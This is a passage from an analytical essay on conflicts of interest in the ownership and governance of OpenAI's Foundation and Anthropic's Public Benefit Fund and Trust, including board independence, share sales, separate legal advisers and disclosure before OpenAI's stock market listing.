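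The agreement with California would not give the state much warning either, because its notice rule doesn't cover ordinary shares. The state could still sue to recover shares given to the federal government, but recovering them would be far harder than stopping the gift.

The proposal would also give the federal government a conflict of interest. Its 5% stake in OpenAI would lose about $4 billion if a safety rule cut the company's value by 10%, so officials would have a financial reason to avoid strict rules, as the Foundation's directors already do.

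### Anthropic's conflicts

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund has less independence from its company than the OpenAI Foundation does.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic Public Benefit Fund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss if the share price falls 10% | $19 billion | about $7.5 billion |
| Who decides on spending | 11 directors, nine of them also on the company's board | the company's seven directors |
| Who could sell or redirect the shares | the Foundation's board | Anthropic's board |
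| Do attorneys general supervise it as a charity? | yes, in California and Delaware | probably not |

Because the Fund is an LLC, its shares are probably legally company property. If Anthropic's board stopped giving, beneficiaries could not ask an attorney general to enforce a charitable purpose, although they can with OpenAI.

Anthropic has separated company spending from charity more clearly than OpenAI has. It said in October that it keeps safety research, biomedical research and discounts for nonprofits inside the company because they have commercial value as well as public benefit. The Fund is for other things, such as payments to people whom AI harms. The separation is still incomplete, because helping displaced workers could reduce public hostility to AI companies and the pressure to regulate or tax them. Anthropic has promised not to use the Fund's shares for lobbying or political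 giving, which rules out the most obvious abuse, but it can still lobby with its other money.

Anthropic's safety decisions involve people with and without a stake in its share price. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who elect most of the board, are not supposed to have a financial stake in Anthropic, so they avoid the OpenAI Foundation's main conflict of interest. They serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit, according to Zinner.

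The founders elect the other three directors through their controlling share. Their own shares were worth about $140 billion at the listing price, and they have pledged $112 billion of that to charity. A 10% fall in the share price would cost them $14 billion, including about $11 billion that they intend to give away. A founder could therefore defend a hurried release with Taylor's argument that a higher share price means more money for charity.

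Giving the shares away soon would reduce this conflict, provided the founders did not give them to foundations they ran. They now have both the votes and the money, but after giving the shares away they would keep control of the company and lose very little from a delay. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, and thinks its stock market filing played down how much the company would sacrifice for safety. Companies have a legal reason to write cautiously in such filings, so this one is only weak evidence of what the founders would do.

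Anthropic's wealth also creates conflicts of interest for the safety groups that scrutinise the company. Suppose a group that spends $5 million a year receives $20 million in Anthropic shares and keeps them. A 10% fall in the share price would cost it $2 million, almost five months of spending, so it would have a reason to soften a report that made Anthropic's models look dangerous. The group can avoid most of this conflict by selling the shares as soon as it is allowed to, or by taking its grants in cash from donor-advised funds.

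Conflicts of interest are harder to manage when the money has only been pledged. The founders can still withdraw their pledges and have named no recipients, so any safety group might hope to receive a share of $112 billion. That hope can discourage criticism even if nobody threatens the critics. The same concern applies to grants from Coefficient Giving, because its funders' charitable money includes a large Anthropic stake. A safety group that wants to stay independent needs donors whose wealth doesn't come from AI, and there are few.

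### Would more independent directors help?

Critics most often ask for a more independent board. For directors without company seats to hold a majority on the Foundation's present board, four of the nine directors who sit on both boards would have to give up one of their roles. In the Danish research, foundation-owned companies did better when fewer people sat on both boards, which supports more separation.

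Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral student at Harvard, make the main argument against it. Their paper *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, which Gioino describes, warns that guardians who can override investors may defeat their own purpose. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever then gave that licensee permanent rights there, which the directors had tried to prevent.

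OpenAI's nonprofit board had a similar experience in 2023 when it fired Altman. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within days. The directors who had worried most about safety lost their seats. Fried therefore prefers Anthropic's arrangement, in which a large enough majority of investors could abolish the Trust, because he thinks this keeps the trustees from going too far. But investors could also use this power against trustees who were right about a danger that the investors preferred to ignore.

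The two cases are strong evidence that directors are unlikely to win a fight with a company's staff and investors. They are much weaker evidence about share sales and grants, because employees are unlikely to resign over whether the Foundation buys bonds. The Foundation could therefore give a committee of directors who don't sit on the company's board the final say on selling shares, on grants that might benefit OpenAI and on any government stake. Kolter and Christiano could form this committee now, though they are AI researchers and would need a financial adviser with no ties to the company.

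A more thorough solution is to separate the money from the control. The Foundation could keep its Class N stock and move its ordinary shares to a new charity with its own board, as Blue Cross did in California in the 1990s. The people deciding on model releases would then have no endowment to protect. Before the recapitalisation, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition made a similar request, asking Bonta to have OpenAI transfer the full value of its nonprofit assets to independent charities, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. OpenAI (2025) rejected the coalition's legal claims in a letter to Bonta that May, including that it had breached a charitable trust.

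The Foundation's directors could probably do this voluntarily if OpenAI consented. They would lose control of one of the world's largest charitable fortunes, which may be why they have not proposed it.

### Lawyers, staff and share sales

The Foundation also needs advisers who do not work for the company. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company signed California's memorandum on behalf of the nonprofit. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the yearly training on directors' duties to the charity. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyer.

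The Foundation most needs separate lawyers when it negotiates with OpenAI, such as over a share buyback or the terms of OpenAI's stock market listing. A legal and oversight team of 20 people at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, only 1% of the Foundation's spending goal. Hiring its own team would also be safer than borrowing OpenAI's employees, who would have to go back to working for the managers they had been checking.

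Scheduled share sales would reduce the conflict itself. After a listing, the Foundation could probably sell about $34 billion of shares a year under Rule 144. If the share price stayed level during the sales, the Foundation would lose about $12 billion from a 10% fall after two years and $5 billion after four, compared with $19 billion if it had sold nothing. A fixed schedule would also spare the directors from choosing each quarter between the charity's need for cash and the company's interest in a high share price. The Foundation would still hold its warrant, so it would still gain from a very risky strategy that happened to succeed.

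### Disclosure before OpenAI's listing

Disclosure would let outsiders check whether the other safeguards work. Not For Private Gain calls for the first annual report to cover when the SSC intervened, how the company informed it of incidents, what staff it has and how directors handle conflicts between their two roles. Most of this would reveal no trade secrets, and the committee could wait until a delayed model is released before describing the delay. The Foundation could also publish a list of all its grants and identify the recipients that buy from OpenAI.

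The planned listing should make some of these conflicts public, because US rules require companies to tell investors about significant deals with their directors' other businesses. Such disclosures can be useful; Anthropic's filing, for example, revealed that its founders could revoke their pledges. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Aguilar and Bracy (2026), who are members of EyesOnOpenAI, urge the Securities and Exchange Commission to pause or set conditions on OpenAI's listing until the company fully discloses its governance risks. They also warn that the regulator has proposed lighter disclosure rules for the most valuable new listings.

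They also claim that no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation got fair value in 2025. Delaware did hire the investment bank Moelis as an independent financial adviser to analyse the deal, but the state's announcement contains no valuation. The coalition has asked Bonta to commission a valuation before the listing, according to the Economic Security Project, which supports its campaign. A published valuation would help even if it showed that the Foundation got fair value, because investors would no longer have to worry that a court might order OpenAI to give the Foundation more shares.

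The listing could also lead OpenAI to renegotiate with the attorneys general. If investors dislike the company's structure, Fried would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the two states to loosen the 2025 agreement. The states would then have the kind of bargaining power they had before the recapitalisation, and could ask for terms they left out of that agreement, such as a schedule for selling shares and a minimum level of spending.
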